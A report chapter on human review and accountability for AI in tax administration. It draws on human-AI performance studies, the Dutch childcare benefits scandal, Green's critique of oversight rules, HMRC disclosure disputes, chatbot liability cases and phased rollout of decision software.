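Sending a case to an official protects the taxpayer only if the official decides it well. Her error rate, h in the formula for the referral threshold, depends partly on the software's advice, which can make her more or less accurate. An authority can't work out that rate from how well she and the software do separately, so it has to measure the rate directly.

### Results from 106 experiments

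The main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI's help. The meta-analysis calculated 370 effect sizes from these results, each comparing people helped by AI with either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

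On average, people with AI advice did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The gap was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) on a scale called Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call an effect of this size small. People with AI advice did better than people alone, by 0.64, so the advice usually helped them.

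| Experiments included | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| People alone did better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 |

Participants in decision tasks chose from a fixed set of options, while those in creation tasks produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to show that the gain on those tasks was real, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In a tax office, ruling on a taxpayer's excuse is a decision task, and drafting the letter that explains the ruling is a creation task.

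The last two rows of the table matter most for tax. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. In the referral formula, h would be the error rate of people with the AI, which was 31% for the hotel reviews and 10% for the birds, compared with 45% and 19% for people alone.

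An official is probably like the bird-watchers when she knows something the software doesn't, for example because she has spoken to the taxpayer. If the data already contains everything relevant, she may be more like the people judging hotel reviews, and her corrections may do more harm than good. As AI improves, the second case is likely to become more common.

The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any one office. The participants, who included doctors, students and online workers, did tasks that researchers had chosen. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis divided the task in advance and gave the AI just the parts it does better. They showed a gain of 0.22, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could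 easily be a loss.

### Experiments with newer models

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and update the estimates as new studies appear. Almost none of its studies were in the earlier set, but the results follow the same pattern. People did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone.

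*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people received advice from an AI that used more than one type of data. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, an explanation in ordinary language, or both. The researchers counted how often participants followed the advice when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong.

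| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Relied appropriately overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate advice and explanations as well | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The overall figure was 63.1% with one of the two additions alone and 63.9% with the other. The extra information seems to have helped only because people followed the advice more often. They didn't get better at telling good advice from bad, and they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. An override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The percentages also imply the advice was right in about 75% of trials, so someone who always followed it would have done better than the average participant in every group.

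Experience doesn't necessarily make people better at using AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, to judge whether tutors had praised students correctly. They had advice from versions of GPT-4 that were up to 88% accurate. People with the advice did better than people without it, but worse than the AI alone. The experienced tutors often overrode correct advice, while people who had never tutored followed the advice more consistently and gained more from it. Judging praise is a narrow task, but a tax authority shouldn't assume that its most senior officials will make the best reviewers.

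According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), nobody has yet established a general method that reliably makes people more accurate with AI help. Feedback is one of the more promising ideas. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that most of the research gave participants little chance to learn, for instance from feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat better results for people and AI working together, though the paper calls this finding tentative. Tax officials often get no such feedback, because a taxpayer who wrongly loses a refund may never complain.

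### How review fails

Automation bias is one reason officials miss mistakes. In the experiment with several types of data, participants with the fullest advice accepted about 65% of the wrong recommendations. This can happen even to conscientious people. If a system is right 98 times out of 100, an official has to check 50 files on average to find one mistake, and after 49 clean files she has good reason to expect the next to be clean too.

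The reviewing official may also have too little time to check each file. If she must clear 60 files in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each. For a 30-page file, that is 16 seconds a page, with no time left to consider the law or write anything down.

Giving reviewers more time won't help if the file contains only the system's summary, as it may in the IRS fraud-case pilot. If the same model wrote both the summary and the recommendation, they may contain the same mistake and therefore look consistent.

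Incentives can also discourage officials from overriding the system. Suppose an official overrides it and releases a refund that turns out to be fraudulent. Her manager will want to know why she ignored the warning. If she agrees to hold back a genuine refund, the taxpayer waits and nobody asks her to explain. Many offices would also require a written justification for overriding but only a click for agreeing. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that reliance on bad advice comes partly from incentives like these and partly from people's own weaknesses. In its experiment, changing the incentives significantly reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. A laboratory reward is much weaker than the fear of a bad appraisal, so the effect in a real office could be larger, or harder to achieve.

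Officials can also lose the ability to review AI output. *Balancing innovation and integrity* (Guglyuvatyy, 2025) reports that the Australian Taxation Office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024. Humans formally oversee the office's decisions against taxpayers, but it has acknowledged that its staff are becoming less able to explain the AI's output.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of registered childcare. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the share runs from a third for high earners to 96% for people on low incomes. A department of the tax authority handled the benefit until the government separated the two. The department paid in advance and worked out the exact entitlement later, so a mistake on an application could leave a family with a large debt.

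From 2011 the department focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of political choices. Pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 the department introduced a risk model for childcare and housing benefits. The fullest account of how it handled childcare benefit applications is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, completed in July 2020.

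The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Each month it scored new applications, and changes to existing ones, from 0 to 1 by comparing them with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. The department approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials, in principle including everything above 0.8.

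One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The head of the department told the regulator that being non-Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score on its own. The department removed the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict mistakes. The regulator found that the model treated people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, although news reports often mention dual nationality as a risk factor.

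When the model selected an application, an official decided whether the family was entitled to the money, so the model's role was advisory. The official knew that the application had a high score but couldn't see which indicators had produced it. The model did decide by itself that a new applicant with a high score had to wait for her first payment until somebody had checked her application. Amnesty International says that selection also suspended payments to families who already received the benefit, while the benefits agency says that it continued to pay them the old amount during the check.

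During a check, officials usually asked parents for more evidence. Parents who tried to find out what was wrong or missing often got no answer. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, could be enough for the department to stop the benefit and demand back everything it had paid. That could easily come to tens of thousands of euros. If the department had labelled a parent a fraudster and wanted more than €3,000 back, it also recorded that the parent had acted with deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking whether this was true, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments.

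The Dutch tax department falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Families lost their homes, went bankrupt and broke up, and people with immigrant backgrounds or low incomes suffered disproportionately. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* repeats a figure from the broadcaster RTL Nieuws that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest-scoring applicants had a household income below €20,000. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all applicants had incomes that low.

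Some parents went to court, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the tax office's position. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the regulator's chairman called those rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness".

The regulator found that the department had broken data protection law by keeping the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, using nationality in the risk model, and using nationality to search for organised fraud. The last two practices were also discriminatory. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible, accepted these conclusions. According to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022), the regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million over the childcare case, and later fined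 the finance ministry €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the following month. In February 2024 a second, broader parliamentary inquiry criticised the model because its indicators lacked statistical relevance and nobody had corrected for bias. It found that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma, and that there were failures well beyond the tax office. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) lists among the inquiry's findings that members of parliament and the press had created a hype.

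### The model's part and the law's part

The agency that now runs the benefits has tried to find out how much harm the model caused. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of these cases.

That percentage can't show whether the model was any good. It may have found many real mistakes, or officials may have punished trivial ones. The study therefore compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 that reached officials in other ways, such as a rule that picked out people with large benefits. It found no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly:

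- For childcare, officials phoned the parent or another party in 96 of 600 cases selected by the model and 77 of 600 comparison cases.
- When parents didn't reply fully to a request for evidence, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 model cases and 14 of 197 comparison cases, although the law required one before they stopped the benefit.
- Leaving aside files chosen because the parent was a known victim, the government had recognised 146 of 500 people in the model group as victims of the scandal, and 145 of 500 in the comparison group.

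However, officials more often marked people in the model group for manual checks of all their future applications, in 233 of 600 childcare cases against 186 of 600 in the comparison group. One high score could therefore lead to years of extra checks, though officials seldom asked these people for new evidence afterwards.

The study has limits. The agency was investigating itself, although two outside professors checked the design and the results. The comparison group for housing benefit proved unsuitable. The researchers recorded only what officials had done, not whether the decisions were right. Some evidence suggests that many were wrong. Of the 67 parents in the childcare model group who had objected or asked for a revision, 46 succeeded.

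Even so, the comparison makes it fairly clear that most of the harm didn't depend on the model. Only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it selected were among the scandal's recognised victims, so most of the tens of thousands of victims must have come to officials' attention some other way. Officials also discriminated without the model. Amnesty International reports that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

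The model helped determine who was checked, and did so unfairly, but law and policy determined what a check could do to a family. An official with every document, plenty of time and a full explanation of the score could still have ruined a family over a missing signature, because the department applied the rules that way. Review can correct a system's mistakes about a case, but it does little against a bad rule that the reviewer must also follow.

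### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Dutch officials could truthfully say that people made every decision on the selected applications. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such assurances can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that called for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. In his reading of the research, the vast majority of studies suggest that people can't reliably do what these policies expect.

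His second argument follows from the first. A government that wants to use a doubtful algorithm promises that an official will make the final decision, which makes the plan look safe enough to approve. When the official fails to catch the algorithm's errors, the agency or the software company can blame her. The oversight rule makes a faulty system acceptable without improving it, so the public might have been safer with no such rule and an open debate about whether to use the system at all.

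Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency first has to write a justification for using an algorithm in the decision. If the algorithm violates basic rights, is poorly suited to the decision or can't be trusted, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. If the agency proposes human review, it has to provide evidence that the review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency then has to make the justification public, and it can't use the system without democratic approval.

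The Dutch model would have had difficulty passing the first stage, because it used nationality unnecessarily and the department would have had to show that officials could correct a score without seeing how it was produced. The second stage looks like a weaker safeguard. The 2024 inquiry found that politicians and the press were demanding a tougher line on fraud, so a vote in 2013 might well have approved the model.

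There are also good reasons to keep individual review. An institution approves a system based on its average performance, which does little for someone in unusual circumstances, like the woman who filed late because she was in hospital. Green himself doesn't want governments simply to abandon human oversight, and he accepts that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. The experiments support keeping reviewers where they know more than the system does.

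For a tax authority, the most useful part of Green's proposal is the burden of proof. An authority that relies on human review to make an automated system safe should have to show that its reviewers catch errors. Until it can, it should assume they catch none when choosing whether the system decides or only advises.

### Five working measures

Suppose that a taxpayer appeals against a late-filing penalty and encloses a hospital letter, and a system recommends rejecting her appeal. A review that gives the official a real chance to disagree could work like this:

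1. She opens the taxpayer's letter and the original documents, without the system's summary or recommendation.
2. She records a provisional view, such as "accept: in hospital from 28 January to 9 February".
3. The screen then shows the recommendation and the reasons for it. Here, the system has found no admission date in the hospital letter.
4. She looks again, finds the date on the second page and gives her reason for overriding. If she had agreed with the system, she would have had to give a reason for that too, and cite the document that supports it.
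5. The screen doesn't accept a final decision until a minimum time has passed.

The tax authority also gives the reviewer some cases with a known error in the recommendation, without telling her which they are. It removes these cases before anything reaches a taxpayer, and afterwards tells her which errors she caught and which she missed.

The evidence for these measures is uneven, and most of it comes from laboratories.

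| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the advice | Fairly good but indirect: prompting people to deliberate can reduce overreliance |
| Supply the original documents | Mostly logic: nobody can notice an omission from a summary without seeing what it summarises |
| Require reasons for agreeing as well as overriding | Indirect: changed incentives reduced overreliance in an experiment |
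| Set a minimum review time | Weak: it prevents instant approval, but an official can wait without reading |
| Insert known errors and give feedback | Good as a way to measure review, tentative as a way to improve it |

*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises the research on deliberation and reports that people tend to dislike the designs that help them rely less on bad advice. An authority should therefore expect complaints from staff and shouldn't treat them as proof that a measure has failed. The summary also notes that reliance can change without any change in the trust people report, so a staff survey is a poor substitute for a test of reliance. In the paper's own experiment, each participant received three answers from a language model, two of which contained a planted error that broke one of the task's requirements.

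The meta-analysis found that explanations of the AI's advice made no significant difference to joint performance, and other studies found that they can make people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice. Explanations are still useful to taxpayers who want to challenge a decision, but it seems safer to show them to the official only after she has recorded her own view.

All of this takes staff time, so an authority may have to apply the full procedure to its most serious decisions and review fewer of the rest. Reviewing fewer decisions carefully probably protects people better than quickly confirming ten times as many.

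### What a 1% override rate can mean

Authorities often already know what share of recommendations officials override, but they can learn very little about review from that number alone. Two offices could each handle 10,000 cases and override 1% of recommendations, yet differ in how well they review them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations from the system | 100 | 1,000 |
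| Wrong recommendations that officials override | 90 | 60 |
| Correct recommendations that officials override | 10 | 40 |
| Total overrides | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 980 |

In office B, officials let through 94% of the system's mistakes and add 40 of their own, so review reduces wrong decisions only from 1,000 to 980. At £40 each, the reviews cost £400,000, or £20,000 for each mistake avoided. Even office A, which has a good system and alert officials, pays £5,000 for each mistake avoided, so it too needs a referral threshold.

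Planted errors quickly show the difference between the two offices. If each receives 50, officials in A should catch about 45 and officials in B about three. The result is less precise for a single official. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true detection rate could be from roughly 50% to 85%, so an authority should pool results across a team before drawing conclusions.

The authority can also give a second official 200 cases in which officials agreed with the system, without showing her the recommendations or the original decisions. If she judges them correctly, she will probably find no mistakes in office A and about 19 in office B. This check uses real errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

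A high rate of disagreement doesn't prove that review works either. Dutch officials left the benefit unchanged or increased it in 30–40% of the applications that the model selected, so they weren't confirming every warning, yet many families still suffered badly. A target for overrides would be worse than no target. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, overrides added more than twice as many errors as they corrected, and officials under pressure to disagree more often could easily do the same.

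## Who answers for the decision

Even good reviewers miss some mistakes. When they do, the taxpayer needs somebody who can explain the decision, correct it and prevent the same mistake from affecting other people. This is usually called accountability, and it is hard to check as a whole but fairly easy in parts.

Suppose a woman files her tax return more than a year late because she was seriously ill. A system wrongly classifies her as having deliberately withheld information, which raises her penalty from £300 to £2,800. An auditor who started from her penalty letter could check six things.

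| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Which official must explain penalties of this kind, and can that official change the system or stop it? |
| Notice | Did the authority tell her that it had used software, and for what? |
| Reasons | Did the authority identify the facts that made it think she acted deliberately, and the legal provision it applied? |
| Record | Could a stranger reconstruct the decision two years later from the data, the version of the software, its output and whatever an official saw or changed? |
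| Appeal | Can she reach a person who will look at the evidence afresh and has the power to cancel the penalty? |
| Compensation | If she wins, can she recover her other losses, such as bank charges and her accountant's fee, as well as the extra £2,500? |

An authority can have some of these parts and lack others. When Peter Marano challenged his penalties, HMRC's records showed that its system had issued them, but not who had authorised it. With a learned system, the authority also has to keep the version that made the decision, because the developers may have replaced it by the time of an appeal. Running the woman's case through the new model would only show how the new model treats it.

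Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, the UK government's public record for its AI chatbot, lists the Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner. Naming a post works better than naming a person, who may leave. But a title doesn't prove that its holder has any power. If a supplier runs the software and the official can only forward complaints, the authority has not named a real owner.

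### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

People normally blame someone for a result only if that person could foresee it and had some control over it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out that a machine that learns from data can do things neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. He argued that it would then be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine can't take the blame itself.

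In the penalty example, the model may have learned from past cases that people who move house twice in a year and ignore letters are usually hiding something. The woman had moved in with her sister and then into a nursing home to recover. No programmer wrote that pattern, the test results looked good, and no officer saw her file. Nobody seems to have done anything wrong, yet she has a bill for £2,800. (The £100 late-filing penalty leaves no such gap, because people wrote the rule and can read it.)

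But the gap is narrower than it looks. The authority could predict that some people would get wrong penalties, even though nobody could predict that this woman would be one of them. If tests show a 2% error rate and the authority issues 50,000 penalties, it should expect about 1,000 wrong ones. Going ahead anyway was a human decision, and so was how easily those 1,000 taxpayers could get their money back.

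The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. Blaming her protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that uses it. Green makes much the same complaint about human-oversight rules.

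Suppose an officer did review the woman's file. The officer had eight minutes, a summary that left out the hospital letter, and a recommendation from a system that had been right in the last 49 cases. She confirmed the penalty, and her name is on the notice. After a complaint, the officer's manager finds that she never opened the attachment, gives her a warning and closes the matter. The system continues to leave hospital letters out of its summaries. A fair inquiry would also establish who set the eight-minute pace and who approved the summaries.

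The tax authority remains answerable in both versions. It chose the system and benefits from its speed, and it can cancel the penalty, pay the woman back and fix the fault. None of this depends on finding an individual to blame, just as an employer usually has to put right an employee's mistake at work. Matthias was mainly concerned with moral responsibility, so this reply doesn't refute him. But the woman mostly needs her money and an explanation, and the authority can give her both without settling who was morally at fault.

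If only the institution is responsible, a department can apologise, pay out of public funds and carry on as before. Making a named official responsible for the system as well makes that harder. She needs regular information about the system's errors and the power to stop it. Without both, she would just be a more senior person taking the blame for errors she had little power to prevent.

### Reasons reconstructed after the event

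An officer who relied on an opaque model can offer only her own interpretation of its output, but Nathwani wants taxpayers to receive the actual reason for a decision. He thinks a right to an independent review doesn't make up for a poor first explanation, partly because explanations also provide a continuing check on whether the system works. HMRC might therefore have to start with simpler "glass box" models, whose workings people can follow.

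Existing UK law helps taxpayers only a little. According to Nathwani, the courts increasingly expect public bodies to give reasons, but there still seems to be no general common-law duty to do so. Data protection law requires explanations only in some circumstances, and it is unclear what they must contain.

An authority can meet part of the concern by giving reasons that anyone can check against the law, whatever happened inside the model. If HMRC tells a taxpayer that her return was due on 31 January and arrived on 9 February, and cites the provision, she can check everything that matters. Whether the penalty is right doesn't depend on how the software reached it. Human officers can also rationalise, for example by finding respectable grounds to penalise a taxpayer whose tone they dislike, and an appeal usually tests those grounds, not the officer's motives.

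This works less well for discretionary decisions, because the law may allow many different outcomes. Suppose a model recommends reducing a penalty by 20% to reflect the quality of a taxpayer's disclosure. The officer explains that the taxpayer came forward voluntarily but was slow to send his bank statements. These reasons are true and relevant, but they would support a 40% reduction equally well. One way to check is to give a second official the evidence and the written reasons, without the figure, and see whether she reaches roughly the same reduction. If she doesn't, the reasons probably didn't determine the result.

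Correct reasons can also hide unfair selection. A Dutch official could point to a signature that was missing from a childcare contract, even though the model had selected the family partly because of nationality. Each family's letter would look sound by itself. Only someone who compared many cases could have found the discrimination, so an agency has to test for it across the whole caseload as well as give individuals reasons.

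Nathwani wants safeguards that taxpayers can enforce in court, which the government's existing AI codes are not. They could take the form of a tax-specific AI statute or an AI charter for HMRC. His main proposals are:

- HMRC would tell taxpayers when it used AI in a decision that directly affects them, and explain why the system reached that result in their case.
- It would publish information about its models, including those that assess risk, and about how it trained them.
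- It would use large, diverse and reliable training data, and retrain each system at set intervals.
- It would test each system before using it. If the system makes discretionary decisions, officers would then independently decide a share of the live cases, perhaps half at first and a quarter later.
- It would audit each system every year, with particular attention to groups of taxpayers who are poorly represented in the data.

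He also wants a way to correct wrong results that HMRC has already passed to other departments, since those departments may have based their own decisions on them.

Nathwani suggests that individual risk scores might be exempt from the duties to notify and explain, provided HMRC publicly discloses that it uses AI for scoring. That seems reasonable for a score that only leads an officer to read a return, but not for one used to hold back a refund. His main recommendations include neither a named owner nor compensation, so an authority that adopted all of them would still need to add both.

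Public disclosure has been slow. UK government departments are supposed to publish records describing their algorithms, but Nathwani found none from HMRC as of August 2024. HMRC has since published one for a digital assistant that answers questions by matching keywords and phrases, a much less sensitive tool than Connect.

### The Elsbury case

Tom Elsbury, whose business specialises in tax relief for research and development (R&D), tried to find out whether HMRC was using AI on companies' claims. He had seen HMRC letters with American spellings and many dashes, and some of the letters didn't fit the facts of the claim. In December 2023 he made a freedom of information request asking what HMRC's R&D compliance team used language models for, how it protected confidential data, what rules on human oversight applied and what HMRC planned to do next.

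HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it, because disclosure could harm tax collection. It repeated this after an internal review. While the Information Commissioner's Office was investigating Elsbury's complaint, HMRC changed its position and refused to confirm or deny that it held the information. The Commissioner accepted this, on the grounds that uncertainty helps to deter fraud.

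Elsbury appealed and won in August 2025. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal compared HMRC's change of position to trying "to force the genie back in its bottle". It found that HMRC had produced no evidence that an answer would help fraudsters. It also found that HMRC's silence was reinforcing the belief that its officers used AI, perhaps without permission, and could discourage companies from making genuine claims. The tribunal ordered HMRC to state whether it held each part of the information, and then to supply it or give reasons for refusing.

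The panel also found, on the balance of probabilities, that HMRC's letters indicated the use of AI. That finding carries limited weight, because nobody attended the hearing to dispute Elsbury's evidence, and dashes are common in human writing too. It also concerns only how HMRC wrote its letters, and the panel didn't find that AI had decided any claims.

Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of ‘cover-up’ over staff’s unauthorised use of AI*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes what followed. HMRC answered that its R&D compliance team did not use generative AI, which was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". Unnamed sources claimed that individual caseworkers had used it anyway in 2023, and that HMRC had disciplined a number of staff. Elsbury called the answer "smoke and mirrors". HMRC insisted that a human opens, manages and decides every enquiry.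 The advisory firm Azets, in *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used in assessing R&D claims*, adds that HMRC gave no details about how it limits informal use by caseworkers. (Azets sells advice on such claims, as does Elsbury.)

Both accounts could be true, if HMRC never adopted the tools but a few caseworkers used them anyway. HMRC's original admission that it held information does not rule this out, because Elsbury had also asked about policies and future plans. But a company that received an odd letter cannot find out which account applies to it. Elsbury told the tribunal that small companies have to write to a shared email address and get replies with no individual's name on them. He knew of some that had repaid relief worth £5,000 to £10,000 because answering HMRC's enquiries would have meant too much time, stress and legal fees.

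If caseworkers did paste confidential research into a public chatbot, HMRC had good reason to discipline them, but that does nothing for the companies concerned. HMRC would also need to trace the letters, tell the recipients and look at their claims again, which it can do only if it kept a record of how staff wrote each letter.

### Responsibility for a chatbot's answers

A wrong answer from a tax chatbot can lead to a penalty, even though the chatbot decides nothing. The best-known ruling on a similar problem is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt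 booked two flights at full price, and Air Canada refused a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

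The South African Revenue Service (SARS) takes a position closer to Air Canada's. Its AI assistant, Lwazi, answers general questions and gives taxpayers their account balances and refund status. SARS's *Privacy Policy* states that it "accepts no liability or responsibility" for the use of Lwazi's information in tax returns. Setho's *Use of AI by SARS does impact on taxpayers' rights* quotes Gert van Heerden of the South African Institute of Taxation, who contrasts this with SARS's written guidelines, for which it generally does take responsibility. The contrast may be slightly overstated, since SARS's *Disclaimer and Limitation of Liability* also excludes, as far as the law permits, liability for material on its online filing site.

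The UK government launched GOV.UK Chat in its app in May 2026. According to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), the chatbot answers questions in everyday language using 80,000 pages of official guidance. The government's tests put its accuracy at 90% across all topics. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports lower accuracy in a small test on tax. The chatbot said that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a lot of tax.

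A taxpayer who relies on HMRC's guidance may have a "legitimate expectation" that HMRC will follow it, even if the guidance is wrong. Monckton Chambers' *The Quick Guide to Legitimate Expectation in Tax Cases* (2018) says that HMRC's statement must be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualification, and that a taxpayer who asks for a ruling must disclose all the facts. Pinsent Masons' *'Sophisticated taxpayer' could rely on HMRC published guidance* describes a case in which the Upper Tribunal let even a well-advised travel company rely on published guidance, because holding the company to the law would have been unfair or an abuse of power.

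A chatbot's answer will rarely pass that test. The consumer group Which? points out that GOV.UK Chat repeatedly tells people to check the official guidance and links to it, so a wrong answer is unlikely to overturn a penalty. It is also unclear whether an answer counts as a statement by HMRC, since the Government Digital Service runs the chatbot. The chatbot's accountable owner can correct the answer about the house but has no power over the penalty that follows from it.

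Nathwani asks whether HMRC should be bound by a language model's answers to taxpayers, and leaves the decision to policymakers. He suggests that these answers deserve more weight than an ordinary web page because they respond to one person's question, whereas a reader of a web page has to work out for herself how the rules apply. He also asks whether relying on a wrong answer should reduce a penalty, and how long HMRC should keep the conversation as evidence.

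A sensible compromise would be for the tax to remain due but for HMRC to cancel any penalty. Parliament sets the tax, and two people who gave away identical houses shouldn't owe different amounts because the chatbot gave one of them a wrong answer. A penalty is supposed to punish carelessness, and someone who asks the government's own chatbot an honest, complete question has not been very careless. The taxpayer would have to prove what she asked. Users can see their conversations for 90 days, and the government keeps the logs for 12 months. If she asks in June 2026 about income from the 2026/27 tax year, her return isn't due until 31 January 2028, by which time the log will be gone. LITRG's advice to take screenshots is sound, but it would be fairer if the government kept the record for as long as HMRC can charge the penalty.

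### When the system should only advise

If an authority can't name an accountable owner for a kind of decision, or can't offer an effective appeal, the system should only advise. An appeal is effective if the person affected can afford it and it reaches somebody who can change the result before the harm becomes permanent. For a builder whose account HMRC has frozen, a fair hearing in six months isn't an effective appeal. Making the system advisory doesn't create the missing appeal, but at least a named person considers the case before making the decision.

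The rule takes up a lot of officials' time. Suppose an authority issues 100,000 penalties a year and an official needs half an hour for each. That is 50,000 hours of work, enough for about 31 full-time officials at 1,600 hours a year. If software decided instead and 5% of people appealed, with an hour for each appeal, three or four officials could do the work. An authority therefore has a strong practical reason to set up a good appeal. But a low number of appeals doesn't prove that its decisions are right, because people who are ill or have no adviser often don't appeal.

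When a refund decision is delayed, the taxpayer has to wait for the money. A tax authority that has someone responsible for the decision but no effective appeal could reduce these delays by letting software approve claims in full and leaving every refusal to an official, much as Finnish Customs does.

The rule also makes decisions less consistent. One official may accept a hospital letter as an excuse when a colleague would reject it, so the result depends partly on who handles the case. Rule-based software treats identical cases identically, which is an advantage if its rules are right, but under Robodebt it meant the same mistake for everyone. An authority can reduce the differences between officials by giving them written guidance and having two of them decide a sample of the same cases, though this takes even more of their time. Less consistency is lost if the alternative is a language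 model, because the model may also give different answers to the same case.

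## Testing and changing the division of work

The formula for referring cases to officials depends on the error rates of both the software and the officials, and a tax authority that has just bought a system knows neither. The supplier's figures come from other cases and may well overstate the system's accuracy. The safest way to learn both rates is to give the system a little power to decide at first, and more only when its results justify it. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*, an overview of research on tax authorities around the world, also recommends phased roll-outs, with some randomisation where feasible.

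### Five steps to more authority

Suppose a tax authority wants software to handle employees' claims for work expenses.

| Step | What the software does | What the authority must show before the next step | What sends the software back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed cases | Processes old claims with known answers | Errors stay below a limit, overall and in each important group | Errors above the limit, or a serious one that nobody can explain |
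| 2. Alongside officials | Processes live claims, but nobody uses its output | It does about as well on live claims as on closed ones | Clearly worse results on live claims |
| 3. Recommending | Proposes an outcome, and an official decides | Officials decide better with it than without it, and catch planted errors | Officials miss most planted errors, or decide worse than before |
| 4. Deciding low-grade cases | Decides grade 1 claims that meet set conditions | Random checks confirm the error rate, and people with wrong results get them corrected quickly | Too many errors in the random checks, any shared error, or a growing backlog of corrections |
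| 5. Widening | Takes on one more kind of claim, or larger amounts | The new kind of claim has passed the earlier steps separately | The same as at step 4, and it loses the new claims first |

The authority should write down its limits before each step begins, because people who have spent two years building a system will find it easy to explain away a bad result.

The closed claims should be newer than the ones the developers used for training, because a system can do well on cases it has already seen. Old decisions also contain mistakes. If officials get 3% of claims wrong, 3,000 closed claims include about 90 with a wrong "known" answer, too many for a test meant to show an error rate of 0.1%. A second official should therefore review every claim where the software's answer differs from the one on file, and a sample of those where the answers match, deciding each claim afresh.

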